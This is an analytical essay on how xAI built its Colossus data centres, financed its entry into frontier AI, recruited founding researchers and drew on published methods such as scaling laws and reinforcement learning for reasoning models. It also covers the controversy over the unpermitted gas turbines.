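If Grok 3 had failed in early 2025, the amount xAI could have recovered would have depended on the rental market for its chips. At $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 chips in constant use earn $1.75 billion a year. At that rate, xAI would have needed about two years and eight months to earn back the $4.7 billion cost of the cluster and its building, before paying for electricity and staff. By then, newer chips would have pushed the rental price down. xAI would probably have lost a good part of its money, but far from all of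 it.

The market turned out much better than that in 2026. Since May, Anthropic has rented all of Colossus 1, the original part of the complex, for $1.25 billion a month. At that rate, fifteen months' rent would equal all the AI segment's spending on buildings and equipment from 2023 to 2025, including Colossus 2. Teslarati reports that Google's contract, which began in October and runs to June 2029, covers about 110,000 Nvidia chips for $920 million a month. That is about $11.50 per chip-hour. Google probably gets newer and faster chips than the H100, so this does not mean that rents for the same hardware have risen almost sixfold.

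Reflection AI, a start-up that builds open-weight models, pays SpaceX $150 million a month for computing under a contract that began in July, according to Asianet Newsable. SpaceX now rents computing to at least three other developers, including Reflection. These rentals brought in most of the AI segment's $7.6 billion of revenue in the third quarter, Sriram reported.

Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* argues that the Anthropic deal establishes the computing as a business asset whatever happens to Grok. Morningstar reasons that if Grok were what protected SpaceX from competition, SpaceX would be unlikely to rent Anthropic the servers that train Grok. The argument is persuasive about the hardware, and it suggests that investors in xAI ran less risk than they seemed to in 2024. But they could not have known that computing would be so scarce two years later, and in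 a year of surplus the same purchase would have looked like a very expensive mistake.

The income is also less secure than the contracts' size suggests. With all the promised capacity delivered, Anthropic's payments are due to reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026, and its commitments could total $120.5 billion through 2029. But Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* reports that Anthropic can end the agreements on 90 days' notice once fixed periods expire in January and March 2027. Either side can end Reflection's contract after the first three months, also on 90 days' notice.

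Such an exit would hurt SpaceX, because one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter, or about $5 billion. If all of that was rent, it made up two-thirds of the AI segment's revenue. In November, Anthropic's executives reportedly told analysts that the deal would not continue beyond the second quarter of 2027. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, wrote that Anthropic might not renew its contract for about 50,000 H200s, a slightly newer chip than the H100. If everything ended in June 2027, SpaceX would collect about $22 billion from December 2026 onwards, less than a fifth of the possible total.

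Musk replied that Anthropic had told him it was "extremely likely" to keep renting and wanted "significantly more". He said Google had also expressed interest in renting more, but gave no amount or date. Outsiders cannot check what the companies have told each other. SemiAnalysis had reported that SpaceX was cutting its prices for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 per chip-hour to between $10 and $12. Musk agreed that small clusters were getting cheaper but said rents for large connected ones were rising. The notice period also gives SpaceX some freedom, since it could take back its computing for Grok or rent it to someone who pays more.

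The AI segment has barely begun to recover its newer spending. It made an operating profit of $431 million in the third quarter, but its capital spending was 38 times as large. Hargreaves Lansdown expects SpaceX to need more cash within six months, although it thinks the company could fund itself by 2028 on an optimistic view.

### Whether the money depended on Musk

Musk's name clearly helped xAI raise money. The investors in the May 2024 round included many of his most loyal backers, who had also backed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk’s xAI raises $6bn in bid to challenge OpenAI* (2024). Fortune named six investors in that round besides Prince Alwaleed, and four of them (Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, Valor and Vy) also appear among SpaceX's top investors in Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. Valor's founder sits on SpaceX's board. People who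 had already made money with Musk were probably more willing than most to value a company with little to sell at $18 billion.

Musk's other companies contributed less before Grok 3 than after it. In December 2023 he had Nvidia redirect 12,000 H100s meant for Tesla to X, and Tesla took chips from X's later orders in exchange. At the price assumed above, the chips were worth nearly $400 million, but the main benefit was getting them early, when developers were queuing for chips. SpaceX and Tesla invested $2 billion each only after Grok 3, and the merger that let xAI replace its expensive debt also came later. Without Musk's other companies, xAI might well have struggled to pay for Colossus 2, but Grok 3 did not depend on their cash.

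Several other organizations could also come up with a few billion dollars. When xAI raised its $6 billion, OpenAI had already secured more than $13 billion and Anthropic more than $8 billion, The Irish Times noted. Anthropic did this without a famous billionaire in charge, though it took about three years. Meta's capital spending in 2024 was about seven times that of xAI and X combined. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, which manages around $900 billion, could have covered the full cost of xAI's entry with less than 1% of its assets.

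So the supply of money does not explain why so few companies did what xAI did. Qatar's sovereign fund could have financed a frontier developer of its own, but it bought a stake in xAI instead. That might mean it lacked people who could build one, or only that it thought a share of several companies was a safer investment. Musk sped up xAI's entry by raising $6 billion in a single round when the company was young and its best model was Grok-1.5, so it could order chips in 2024 without first proving itself with a smaller model.

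By late 2026, most investors would find the same position harder to finance, since the hardware alone could cost more than $10 billion. But renting chips offers a cheaper way to enter. Reflection's contract lets it leave after about six months, having paid about $900 million, and doesn't require it to build anything. If it pays as much per chip as Google does, it gets about 18,000 chips, far fewer than the leading developers use. That is still enough to train a serious model, which Reflection can then use to seek more money from investors. However, SpaceX can also end the contract on 90 days' notice.

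## How the Colossus data centre was built so quickly

xAI had to build its own machine, whereas Reflection can rent part of a finished one. xAI had trained Grok-2 on 24,000 H100s rented from Oracle, but in July 2024 Musk said it was building the next cluster itself because that was the fastest way to finish it. He had first been told that a new data centre would take 18 to 24 months.

### An empty factory and a supply of chips

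xAI saved much of that time by not putting up a building. It moved into a factory in south-west Memphis that Electrolux, a Swedish maker of household appliances, had opened in 2012 and closed in 2020. The factory has about 73,000 square metres of floor and stands near a large gas main and a wastewater works that could supply cooling water. xAI considered seven or eight other sites, and Musk took about a week in March 2024 to settle on this one. Many residents and city councillors heard of the plan only around the day of the announcement, in June.

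The factory's main weakness was its grid connection, which could deliver only 8 megawatts. The first 100,000 chips needed about 150 megawatts, so the connection could have powered about 5,300 of them.

xAI also had to get the chips. The best-known part of the supply is the 12,000 H100s that Musk diverted from Tesla in December 2023, but they explain little. X gave up its own orders for January and June 2024 in exchange, according to Reuters' *Musk asks Nvidia to ship AI chips booked for Tesla to X* (2024). The swap therefore brought deliveries forward by up to six months but added nothing to the total. Musk had also not yet chosen Memphis, and 12,000 chips are only 12% of what the first stage of Colossus needed. He defended the swap by saying that Tesla had no place to turn the chips on, Data Center Dynamics reported, because the extension of its Texas factory was unfinished.

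Most of the chips must have come from xAI's own orders. Nvidia's emails also mention Musk's efforts to secure chips for the "world's largest cluster", which xAI planned to start bringing online in June 2024, according to Electrek. So xAI was well into buying chips before the first rack arrived in Memphis.

### Racks, cooling and the network

Dell and Supermicro supplied the servers. A Supermicro rack of the kind xAI used holds 64 H100s, so 100,000 chips fill about 1,560 such racks. The chips in one rack give off 45 kilowatts of heat, several times as much as an ordinary air-cooled rack. In Colossus, liquid runs through metal plates on top of the chips and carries the heat away. R&D World reported that Musk called this a design "nobody's done at scale". Google had been cooling its own AI chips with liquid since 2018, so his claim can be true only of Nvidia's chips, if at all.

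The network was harder to get right. The chips have to combine their results before each new training step, so a slow connection holds up all of them. Ordinary Ethernet, the standard technology for connecting computers, tends to send each stream of data along one path. Two large streams can end up on the same cable and slow each other down while another cable is idle. Builders of AI clusters had mostly avoided this by using InfiniBand, a more specialised kind of network.

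xAI chose a version of Ethernet in which the switches spread traffic over many paths and slow down senders before a queue forms. NVIDIA (2024) reported that this network reached 95% of its possible data throughput in Colossus, compared with 60% for standard Ethernet at that scale. Nvidia sells the equipment, and nobody else has published a test of it in this cluster. But the difference would matter. Suppose that a training step takes 10 seconds, 2 of which go on exchanging data at 95% throughput. At 60%, the exchange takes 3.2 seconds and the whole step 11.2, which would add more than two weeks to a run of 133 days.

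The chips also strain the power supply because they all compute at once and then all wait for data. The cluster's demand can jump by tens of megawatts in a fraction of a second, faster than a gas turbine can respond. To absorb these jumps, xAI put Tesla Megapacks, which are batteries the size of shipping containers, between the power supply and the chips. By May 2025 it had 168 of them at the site. Elon Musk runs both companies, which probably helped, though Tesla also sells Megapacks to other customers.

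### What the 122 days count

xAI has said that it built the first 100,000-chip system in about 122 days and doubled it in roughly 92 more, as Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* reports. Musk gave the first number in a post on 2 September 2024, in which he said that the team had brought Colossus online "from start to finish" in that time, according to Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia Spectrum-X Ethernet bolsters Colossus prowess*.

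Neither Musk's post nor Nvidia's announcement gives a starting date for the 122 days. If they ended with the post, they began in early May 2024. By then Musk had chosen the site, and Electrolux's building had stood there for 12 years. The 122 days could instead have ended on 22 July, when xAI began training on the first chips, which would put the start on 22 March, around the time Musk settled on Memphis.

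The 92 days fit the September end date better. Nvidia wrote on 28 October that xAI was doubling the cluster. Counting 92 days from the start of September leads to the start of December, when Ted Townsend, head of the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business association, described the doubling.

The same sequence explains most of the disagreement about when Colossus became operational. Training began in July with some of the chips, Musk declared all 100,000 online in September, and xAI completed the doubling in December. People have also misread another Nvidia figure, the 19 days between the arrival of the first rack and the start of training. Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer* describes this as the time xAI took to deploy all 100,000 chips, but Nvidia did not claim that every rack was in place when training began. If the first rack arrived in early July and the last by the start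 of September, the crews installed about 26 racks a day.

Nobody outside the project has confirmed that all 100,000 chips ran at once in September. Even if that date is wrong by a month or two, xAI was much faster than the 18 to 24 months Musk had heard it would take. But that estimate was for a new building, so some of the time saved came from reusing an old factory, not from how fast xAI's crews worked.

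### What the cluster made possible

Colossus gave xAI enough computing power for a much larger training run than it could have done on Oracle's chips. At the rates given earlier, 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 40% efficiency, 100,000 H100s perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3 used 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take about 133 days at that rate. Training GPT-4, which used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, would take six days. On the 24,000 chips that xAI rented from Oracle, training Grok 3 would have taken about 18 months.

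The dates are consistent with the estimate of Grok 3's compute. Musk said in early January 2025 that pre-training was complete, about four months after he announced that the cluster was online. In that time, 100,000 chips would have performed about 4.3 × 10²⁶ operations. The extra chips that arrived by December could have shortened the run, or made up for the weeks when some of the first 100,000 were not working. But the agreement is only a weak check on the estimate, because outsiders have to base it largely on what xAI has said about its chips and the length of the run.

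The efficiency is uncertain too. The cost estimate of $430 million assumed 90 days of training, and 100,000 chips would have to run at 59% efficiency to reach Epoch's estimate of the training compute in that time. At 40%, they would need 133 days, and the computing time would cost about $640 million.

If the data centre had taken 18 months from May 2024, xAI would have begun training at this scale in November 2025 and released the model in the spring of 2026. Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November, with an ECI at least 13 points higher than Grok 3's. xAI would have used better methods and newer chips by then, so its model would have been better than Grok 3. But xAI would not have reached the frontier within two years, and investors might not have waited.

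### Gas turbines at the first site

xAI got round the 8-megawatt connection by bringing in gas turbines on trailers. It started with more than a dozen in the summer of 2024. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies Memphis, approved a supply of more than 100 megawatts only in November, when Grok 3 was already in training. The turbines stayed, because the doubled cluster needed about 250 megawatts. In April 2025, aerial pictures showed 35 of them, with a combined capacity of 422 megawatts.

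xAI had no air permit for any of these machines at the time. The Shelby County Health Department, which regulates air pollution in Memphis, said it covered gas-burning generators only if they stayed in one place for more than 364 days. It granted xAI a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, about a year after the first ones had arrived. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, used the manufacturers' data to estimate that the site was emitting 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. These gases irritate the lungs and help form smog. The charity thought this probably made xAI the largest industrial source of them in the city.

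### Colossus 2

On 7 March 2025, less than three weeks after Grok 3's release, xAI bought a warehouse with 93,000 square metres of floor space in another part of Memphis. By 22 August it had installed 119 chillers there, enough to cool about 200 megawatts of computing, according to *xAI's Colossus 2*, an analysis by SemiAnalysis (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025). The site grew into the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts in September 2026 by Epoch AI's estimate.

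In its first months, the site had no visible substation or turbines. After the protests in Memphis, xAI had bought a disused power station just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and run a power line from there to the data centre. At first, it rented most of its turbines. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found that Solaris, a turbine rental company, had about 600 megawatts of turbines and that xAI was using around 400 megawatts of them.

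The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality made this possible in a letter of 29 July 2025, which accepted that a turbine was a "mobile source" and didn't need a power station's permit if it stayed on its trailer and was on the site for no more than twelve months. The first turbines arrived three days later. The table adds up the inventory in the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order*, which the state and xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech signed in July 2026.

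| Date | Temporary turbines in Southaven | Combined capacity (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | 18 | 405 |
| End of January 2026 | 27 | 576 |
| End of March 2026 | 34 | 786 |
| End of May 2026 | 58 | 1,461 |
| 15 July 2026 | 69 | 1,776 |

Gaffney observed in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that by July the site rivalled the state's largest power plants. Its turbines could produce almost twice the power Colossus 2 was using two months later. xAI has not explained the extra capacity, but a plant that cannot rely on the grid needs spare turbines, and the company was still adding chips.

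xAI installed much of this capacity after regulators and campaigners had objected. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stated that even temporary turbines need permits if their emissions exceed the legal thresholds. Nearly two weeks later, thermal drone footage showed more than a dozen turbines still running in Southaven without permits, according to Floodlight's *Thermal Drone Footage Shows Musk’s AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*. Another 42 arrived between March and July. The NAACP, the largest civil-rights organisation in the United States, sued on 14 April over the 27 turbines it knew of. Going by the state's inventory, there were already 37, and xAI brought in 32 more after the suit began.

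The public learned of the expansion slowly. On 14 July, Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* counted 59 turbines, based on correspondence between xAI's consultants and the state. 57 were in Southaven and two were at a site Reuters could not locate. xAI had acknowledged only 27. Reuters' count was already out of date when published, because nine more turbines reached Southaven between 9 and 15 July.

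### The answers from xAI and the regulators

xAI did not reply to Reuters' questions. In court it argued that the turbines were exempt because they were mobile, and that it had relied on the state's letter. The state told Reuters that it had "determined that portable/temporary turbines do not require an air permit". The EPA, despite its statement in January, told Reuters that it was considering more flexible rules for portable units, and it has brought no case against xAI.

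In the July 2026 order, the state agreed that xAI had not broken Mississippi's permit rules. xAI agreed to bring in no more temporary turbines and to remove the existing ones by mid-July 2027. It is replacing them with a permanent plant of 41 turbines, under a permit that the state granted in March 2026 after about seven months. SuperTalk Mississippi reported that xAI had shut down 11 turbines by the end of August, which was the number the order required by then. Seven others had also been on the site for twelve months, but the state let them run until the end of December because parts of the permanent plant were late. xAI said that its turbines used advanced emission controls and that local air quality met or exceeded federal standards.

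The claim about emission controls is only partly right. Fourteen of the 69 turbines have catalysts that remove most of the nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. Those 14 turbines make up 13% of the site's capacity. The other 55 rely on injecting water to cool the flame, which usually cuts these gases much less.

In June the US Department of Justice asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that restricting the turbines could harm national security because American forces use Grok. Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October, and four days later the department filed a new claim that it had the power to end the case (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). On 30 October she also refused xAI's own request for dismissal and ruled that the turbines were not mobile sources under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted. She accepted that the state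 had told xAI its view but did not consider the court bound by it (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

The ruling removes xAI's main defence, but it is not a final judgment. At the end of October, the court had not yet decided whether to halt the turbines while the case continues, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*.

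The fines from a defeat need not be expensive for a company of this size, but an order to switch off the turbines would do much more damage. The NAACP wants penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted one violation a day for each of the 27 turbines in the complaint, the maximum for a full year would be about $1.2 billion, roughly what Anthropic pays in a month to rent Colossus 1.

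### Engineering and the costs to neighbours

The turbines saved at least two months on Grok 3. Without them, xAI could have run only about 5,300 chips until TVA approved more power in November 2024. Full-scale training would have started at least two months later than it did, and Grok 3 would have come out in mid-April 2025 at the earliest. That would have been three weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro and four months after o1, instead of two. The delay could have been much longer, since a utility usually needs time to deliver power after approving it. Waiting for air permits for the turbines would not have been quicker, judging by the seven months the Mississippi permit took.

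The unpermitted power was necessary, but choosing an old factory and installing the equipment quickly mattered more. Together with the turbines, these saved 14 to 20 months compared with the estimate Musk had heard. The turbines would have been useless without a building for the chips, or if the network had taken a year to get working.

At Colossus 2, xAI installed the chillers about as fast as the equipment at the first site, but almost all the early power came from temporary turbines. Waiting for the March 2026 permit would have delayed Colossus 2 by at least seven months and probably more than a year, because xAI could only then have started building the permanent plant, and supply-chain problems have since delayed some of its turbines. xAI also gained less from the extra speed than it had at the first site, because Grok fell further behind on the ECI in 2026 while Colossus 2 was growing.

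The effect on neighbours is harder to measure. Reuters calculated that 30 of the turbines in Southaven could emit nearly 2,500 short tons of nitrogen oxides a year, far above the 100 tons that is enough to require a federal permit. This assumes that they run all year at 80% of capacity, which backup machines would not do. The NAACP's lower estimate, about 1,700 tons for 27 turbines, is also of potential rather than actual emissions.

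Reuters also found that estimated asthma rates exceeded the county average in 27 of the 28 census tracts (small statistical districts) within five miles. The turbines are too new to have caused this, but the rates suggest that people nearby are more vulnerable than most. On the Tennessee side, where residents have no say in Mississippi's permits, 94% of people within that distance are Black, compared with 52% in the county as a whole. Residents also describe a constant drone that keeps children awake, and Gaffney reports that a $7 million sound wall has done little to reduce it.

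xAI could have avoided some of this harm without building more slowly. The 14 turbines with catalysts arrived between August 2025 and January 2026, as quickly as the others, and the state believes they can meet the limits in the permanent plant's permit. xAI might not have found 1,776 megawatts of turbines like these to rent. But the exemption gave it little reason to look, because the state asked only for whatever extra controls were available for portable turbines.

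### Whether rivals have caught up in building speed

In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that xAI had done in six months what took Oracle, OpenAI and the data-centre builder Crusoe 15 months, measured by installed cooling. Cooling is installed before the chips are working, and xAI again had the advantage of an existing building, but those two points don't easily explain a nine-month difference.

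xAI did not keep up that lead over its own forecasts. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported that a gigawatt might be possible only three months after the first 200 megawatts, or around the end of 2025. In September 2026 the site was still slightly short of that. It had grown by an average of 53 megawatts a month since xAI bought the warehouse, compared with about 37 a month for the first stage of Colossus 1 and 13 for the first 200 megawatts of the OpenAI project. By that crude measure no rival has clearly matched xAI, though a fair comparison would need construction dates for all the large sites that opened in 2026.

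Rivals have adopted some of xAI's methods. In 2025 Meta began putting chips in tent-like structures that go up faster than ordinary buildings. Reuters found scores of off-grid power plants planned or under construction for data centres around the United States, many of which got local approval within weeks or months. The largest companies can also build at several sites at once, so they can add computing power quickly even if each site takes longer.

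xAI's approach would be harder to copy now. The Vanguard USA cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory report that puts the wait for some large gas turbines at more than five years. Smaller mobile turbines are quicker to get, but xAI alone accounted for two-thirds of Solaris' order book in 2025. A company starting today would have to pay more for turbines or wait longer than xAI did, which is a barrier to entry even by Stigler's narrow definition.

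## Staff from established laboratories, published methods and rivals' model outputs

When the first chips in Memphis began running in July 2024, xAI was 16 months old and about to attempt a training run far larger than its previous ones. Its researchers had brought some of the knowledge they needed from other laboratories and could learn much more from published papers. Musk has said that the company also trained partly on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

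### The eleven founding researchers

xAI's *Understand the Universe*, the announcement of July 2023, gave the team's former employers as DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Research, Microsoft Research, Tesla and the University of Toronto. The departure dates of Ba, Kroiss, Nordeen, Szegedy and Wu in the table come from The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Kosic's comes from his LinkedIn profile, as Fortune (2024) reported, and Nordeen's earlier job from The Asia Business Daily's *All 11 xAI Co-Founders Leave Company After Three Years*.

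| Researcher | Came from | Earlier work | Left xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jimmy Ba | University of Toronto | Adam, a standard rule for adjusting a network's parameters | February 2026 |
| Igor Babuschkin | DeepMind, OpenAI | AlphaStar, which plays the computer game StarCraft II | August 2025 |
| Zihang Dai | Google | Transformer-XL, a language model for longer texts | March 2026 |
| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI | Engineering for GPT-4 | April 2024 |
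| Manuel Kroiss | DeepMind | Software for reinforcement learning | March 2026 |
| Ross Nordeen | Tesla | Project management in autonomous driving | March 2026 |
| Toby Pohlen | DeepMind | AlphaStar | By early March 2026 |
| Christian Szegedy | Google | Batch normalisation, which makes training more stable | February 2025 |
| Yuhuai (Tony) Wu | Google | Minerva, a language model for mathematics | February 2026 |
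| Greg Yang | Microsoft | μTransfer, a way of tuning large models on small ones | January 2026 |
| Guodong Zhang | DeepMind | Studies of how batch size affects training | March 2026 |

Ba and Szegedy were the most famous names, but Adam and batch normalisation were about ten years old and every laboratory already had them. Babuschkin and Kosic brought more recent experience that xAI could not have got from published work. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists both as contributors, so xAI started with two people who had worked on the model it most wanted to match.

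Yang's research was also unusually relevant. A developer has to choose a learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the parameters. If it is too high, training breaks down, and if it is too low, the run wastes computing time. Nobody can afford to try ten values on a full-sized model, and the best value for a small model is normally wrong for a large one. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang and colleagues showed how to set up a network so that the best settings carry over. For the inner layers of a network trained with Adam, the learning rate has to shrink as the layers get wider:

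rate for the large model = rate for the small model × (small width ÷ large width)

If small trial runs at a width of 256 work best with a learning rate of 0.01, a network 32 times as wide should use about 0.0003. Yang and colleagues tuned a model of 40 million parameters this way and transferred the settings to one of 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as the training. Every rival could read the paper too, but xAI had Yang himself, who presumably knew best where the method fails.

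### What people learn from a large training run

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people can't fully write down. Large training runs produce a lot of it, because they go wrong in ways that small ones don't.

*PaLM* (Chowdhery and colleagues, 2022), Google's account of its 540-billion-parameter model, reports that the model's prediction error jumped on about 20 occasions during training. Each time, the engineers restarted from a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before the jump and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of text. They suspected bad text, but the error didn't jump when they fed the same batches to a different saved copy. The jumps came from a particular combination of text and parameters, which nobody could have predicted by inspecting either one alone.

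The remedy has been published, but someone still has to decide when to apply it. A rising error may pass by itself, or it may mean that a chip has started to produce wrong numbers. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, continuing a ruined run on 100,000 chips for a day costs $4.8 million. But going back too readily discards good work. People who have watched several such runs make these decisions faster and probably better.

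Hardware faults give a rough measure of what that experience is worth. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have about 47 a day, or one every half hour. Engineers who needed ten minutes to restart the run each time would lose a third of the day. With software that restarted it in two minutes, they would lose less than 7% and get 39% more training from the same machines, equivalent to adding 39,000 chips. xAI has not published its own failure rate, and clusters differ, but at this scale a few experienced engineers can clearly be worth more than their salaries.

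### Hiring from competitors and the lawsuits over it

California makes it easy to hire such people. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids contracts that bar someone from working for a competitor, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. OpenAI therefore could not have used such a clause to stop Kosic from joining xAI in May 2023, nor could xAI have used one to stop him from returning to OpenAI 11 months later. English courts do enforce reasonable restrictions of this kind, and DeepMind is based in London. Even so, four of the eleven founders had worked at DeepMind, and xAI had assembled its team by July 2023.

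Employees may not take files or disclose trade secrets, however. xAI sued OpenAI on these grounds in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had poached xAI staff and encouraged them to bring confidential information. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026. In her view, xAI had shown only that eight employees left for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

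The details show how high the bar is. xAI accused two of the eight of stealing source code while they were talking to an OpenAI recruiter, but it did not claim that the recruiter had told them to do it (Engadget, *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*). Nor did it allege that any of the eight had used stolen secrets once they worked at OpenAI, according to North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2026). xAI then asked for six months to investigate. Lin refused on the grounds that it should have investigated before it sued (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI*, 2026).

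She dismissed xAI's amended complaint on 15 June and did not allow xAI to amend it again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her reasoning that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. xAI can now continue against OpenAI only by appealing. The ruling does not decide xAI's separate suit against a former engineer who had planned to join OpenAI.

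The reasoning would also have protected xAI in 2023 if it had asked Kosic and Babuschkin in general terms about their work at OpenAI, as long as it didn't induce them to hand over secrets. This freedom let xAI assemble a team in four months, but it also meant xAI had little protection when members of that team began to leave.

### The departure of all eleven

Nearly the whole founding team stayed through the development of Grok 3. Kosic was the only founder to leave before pre-training finished in early January 2025, and Szegedy left in the month of the release. Nine were still there when Grok 4 came out in July. By 11 February 2026 six had left, and Fortune (2026) described internal tensions over the pace of product development. Ba reportedly resigned amid demands for better model performance. Nordeen was the last to leave, on 27 March.

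On 12 March, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, in a post quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that he compared this to what Tesla had once gone through. His verdict is odd, given that xAI had caught up with OpenAI in under two years and SpaceX had valued it at $250 billion a month earlier.

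The Next Web argued that the problem was organisational and that capital cannot rebuild a research culture after its creators have left. Grok's results give this some support. Its lag on the ECI grew from about three months in February 2026, when at most five of the founders remained, to more than eight in April, when none did. But April's model, Grok 4.3 Beta, came out only three weeks after Nordeen left, too soon for the last departures to explain much. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, which xAI finished without any of the founders, were slightly closer to the frontier. Poor results may also have caused some of the departures.

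Part of what the founders knew had presumably passed into xAI's software and to colleagues who stayed. xAI had more than 1,200 employees in 2025, including a large division of data annotators, who wrote and rated answers for training. It laid off 500 of the annotators that September. xAI can survive losing eleven people from a research staff of hundreds, but finding eleven such people at the start may have been harder, and hiring them has since become more expensive. Meta has reportedly offered top researchers up to $300 million over four years. At that price, eleven people would cost $3.3 billion, more than half the estimated cost of xAI's whole entry.

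### What anyone could read in 2023

xAI's founders did not have to bring any secrets to build a decent first model. Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani and colleagues, 2017). As a transformer processes each token, it calculates how relevant every earlier token is and mixes in information from them accordingly.

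Papers on scaling laws told developers how large to make a model. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that most developers were using too many parameters and too little text. Their own Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, beat DeepMind's Gopher, which had four times the parameters and cost about as much compute to train. The results imply roughly 20 tokens per parameter. With the rule that training takes six operations per parameter and token, this gives

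training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 120 × parameters²

For Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 3's compute, 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, the formula gives a model of about 2 trillion parameters trained on 39 trillion tokens. A newcomer could therefore calculate a sensible starting point from a public paper, though developers often train a smaller model for longer because it is cheaper to run afterwards. Nobody outside xAI knows whether Grok 3 matched these figures.

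OpenAI had also explained how to turn the resulting model into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how people wrote good answers and ranked the model's attempts. The researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings and used its scores for reinforcement learning. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

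Grok-1's weights and the code that xAI published with them show how closely the company followed the literature. The code uses JAX, Google's free software for this kind of computing, and Haiku, a library that DeepMind built on top of it. The model is a transformer with 64 layers. Each layer has eight "experts", which are separate blocks of parameters, and the model picks two of them for each token. Google had described that arrangement in 2020. An expert has about 0.6 billion parameters, so

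0.6 billion × 8 experts × 64 layers ≈ 309 billion

which is nearly all of the model's 314 billion. Since only two experts in eight work on a token, the model uses about 82 billion parameters at a time. It therefore needs about a quarter of the computing per token that an ordinary model of its size would.

Grok-1's least standard feature is a small one, a cap of 30 on the scores it uses to compare tokens, which keeps them from growing out of control. Google described using the same technique in its Gemma 2 model three months after xAI released Grok-1's code. The cap looks like a precaution that engineers add after seeing training go wrong.

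By xAI's own figures, Grok-1 scored 73% on MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge, compared with 70% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4. So in the autumn of 2023, a small experienced team using mostly public methods slightly outscored the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, which was then about a year old. The result was respectable for four months' work but still far from the frontier.

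Grok-1's weights reveal the design of the network but not the text xAI chose, how it cleaned that text or how it ran the training. The leading developers had stopped publishing those details too. OpenAI's GPT-4 report gave no details of the model's size, data or training method, and cited competition as one of the reasons. Grok-1 is also weak evidence about Grok 3, which came out 15 months after Grok's first preview and whose weights xAI has not released.

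### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. OpenAI said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning and showed that results improved with more training and more reasoning time. It did not publish the method, and users could see only a summary of the model's reasoning.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, described a working method in *DeepSeek-R1* on 20 January 2025. In this version of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and what counts is how an attempt's score compares with the rest of the group:

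advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If two of eight attempts are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct attempts get an advantage of +1.7 and the wrong ones −0.6. When all eight are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard. DeepSeek used this method on a model that had only been pre-trained and raised its score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 15.6% to 71%.

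xAI launched Grok 3 with a reasoning mode on 17 February, 28 days after DeepSeek's paper and five months after o1. It is tempting to conclude that xAI copied DeepSeek. Four weeks would have been very little time to read the paper, write the software, train a huge model with it and test the result, though a team that already had most of this in place could have used the paper to improve it.

Several developers had also built reasoning models without the paper. Alibaba and Google both released theirs before the end of 2024, and Moonshot, another Chinese company, published a similar method on the same day as DeepSeek. xAI had its own expert in Tony Wu, who led its reasoning team and had co-written *STaR* in 2022. *STaR* describes a forerunner of this approach. A model writes out its reasoning and is then trained on the attempts that reach the right answer.

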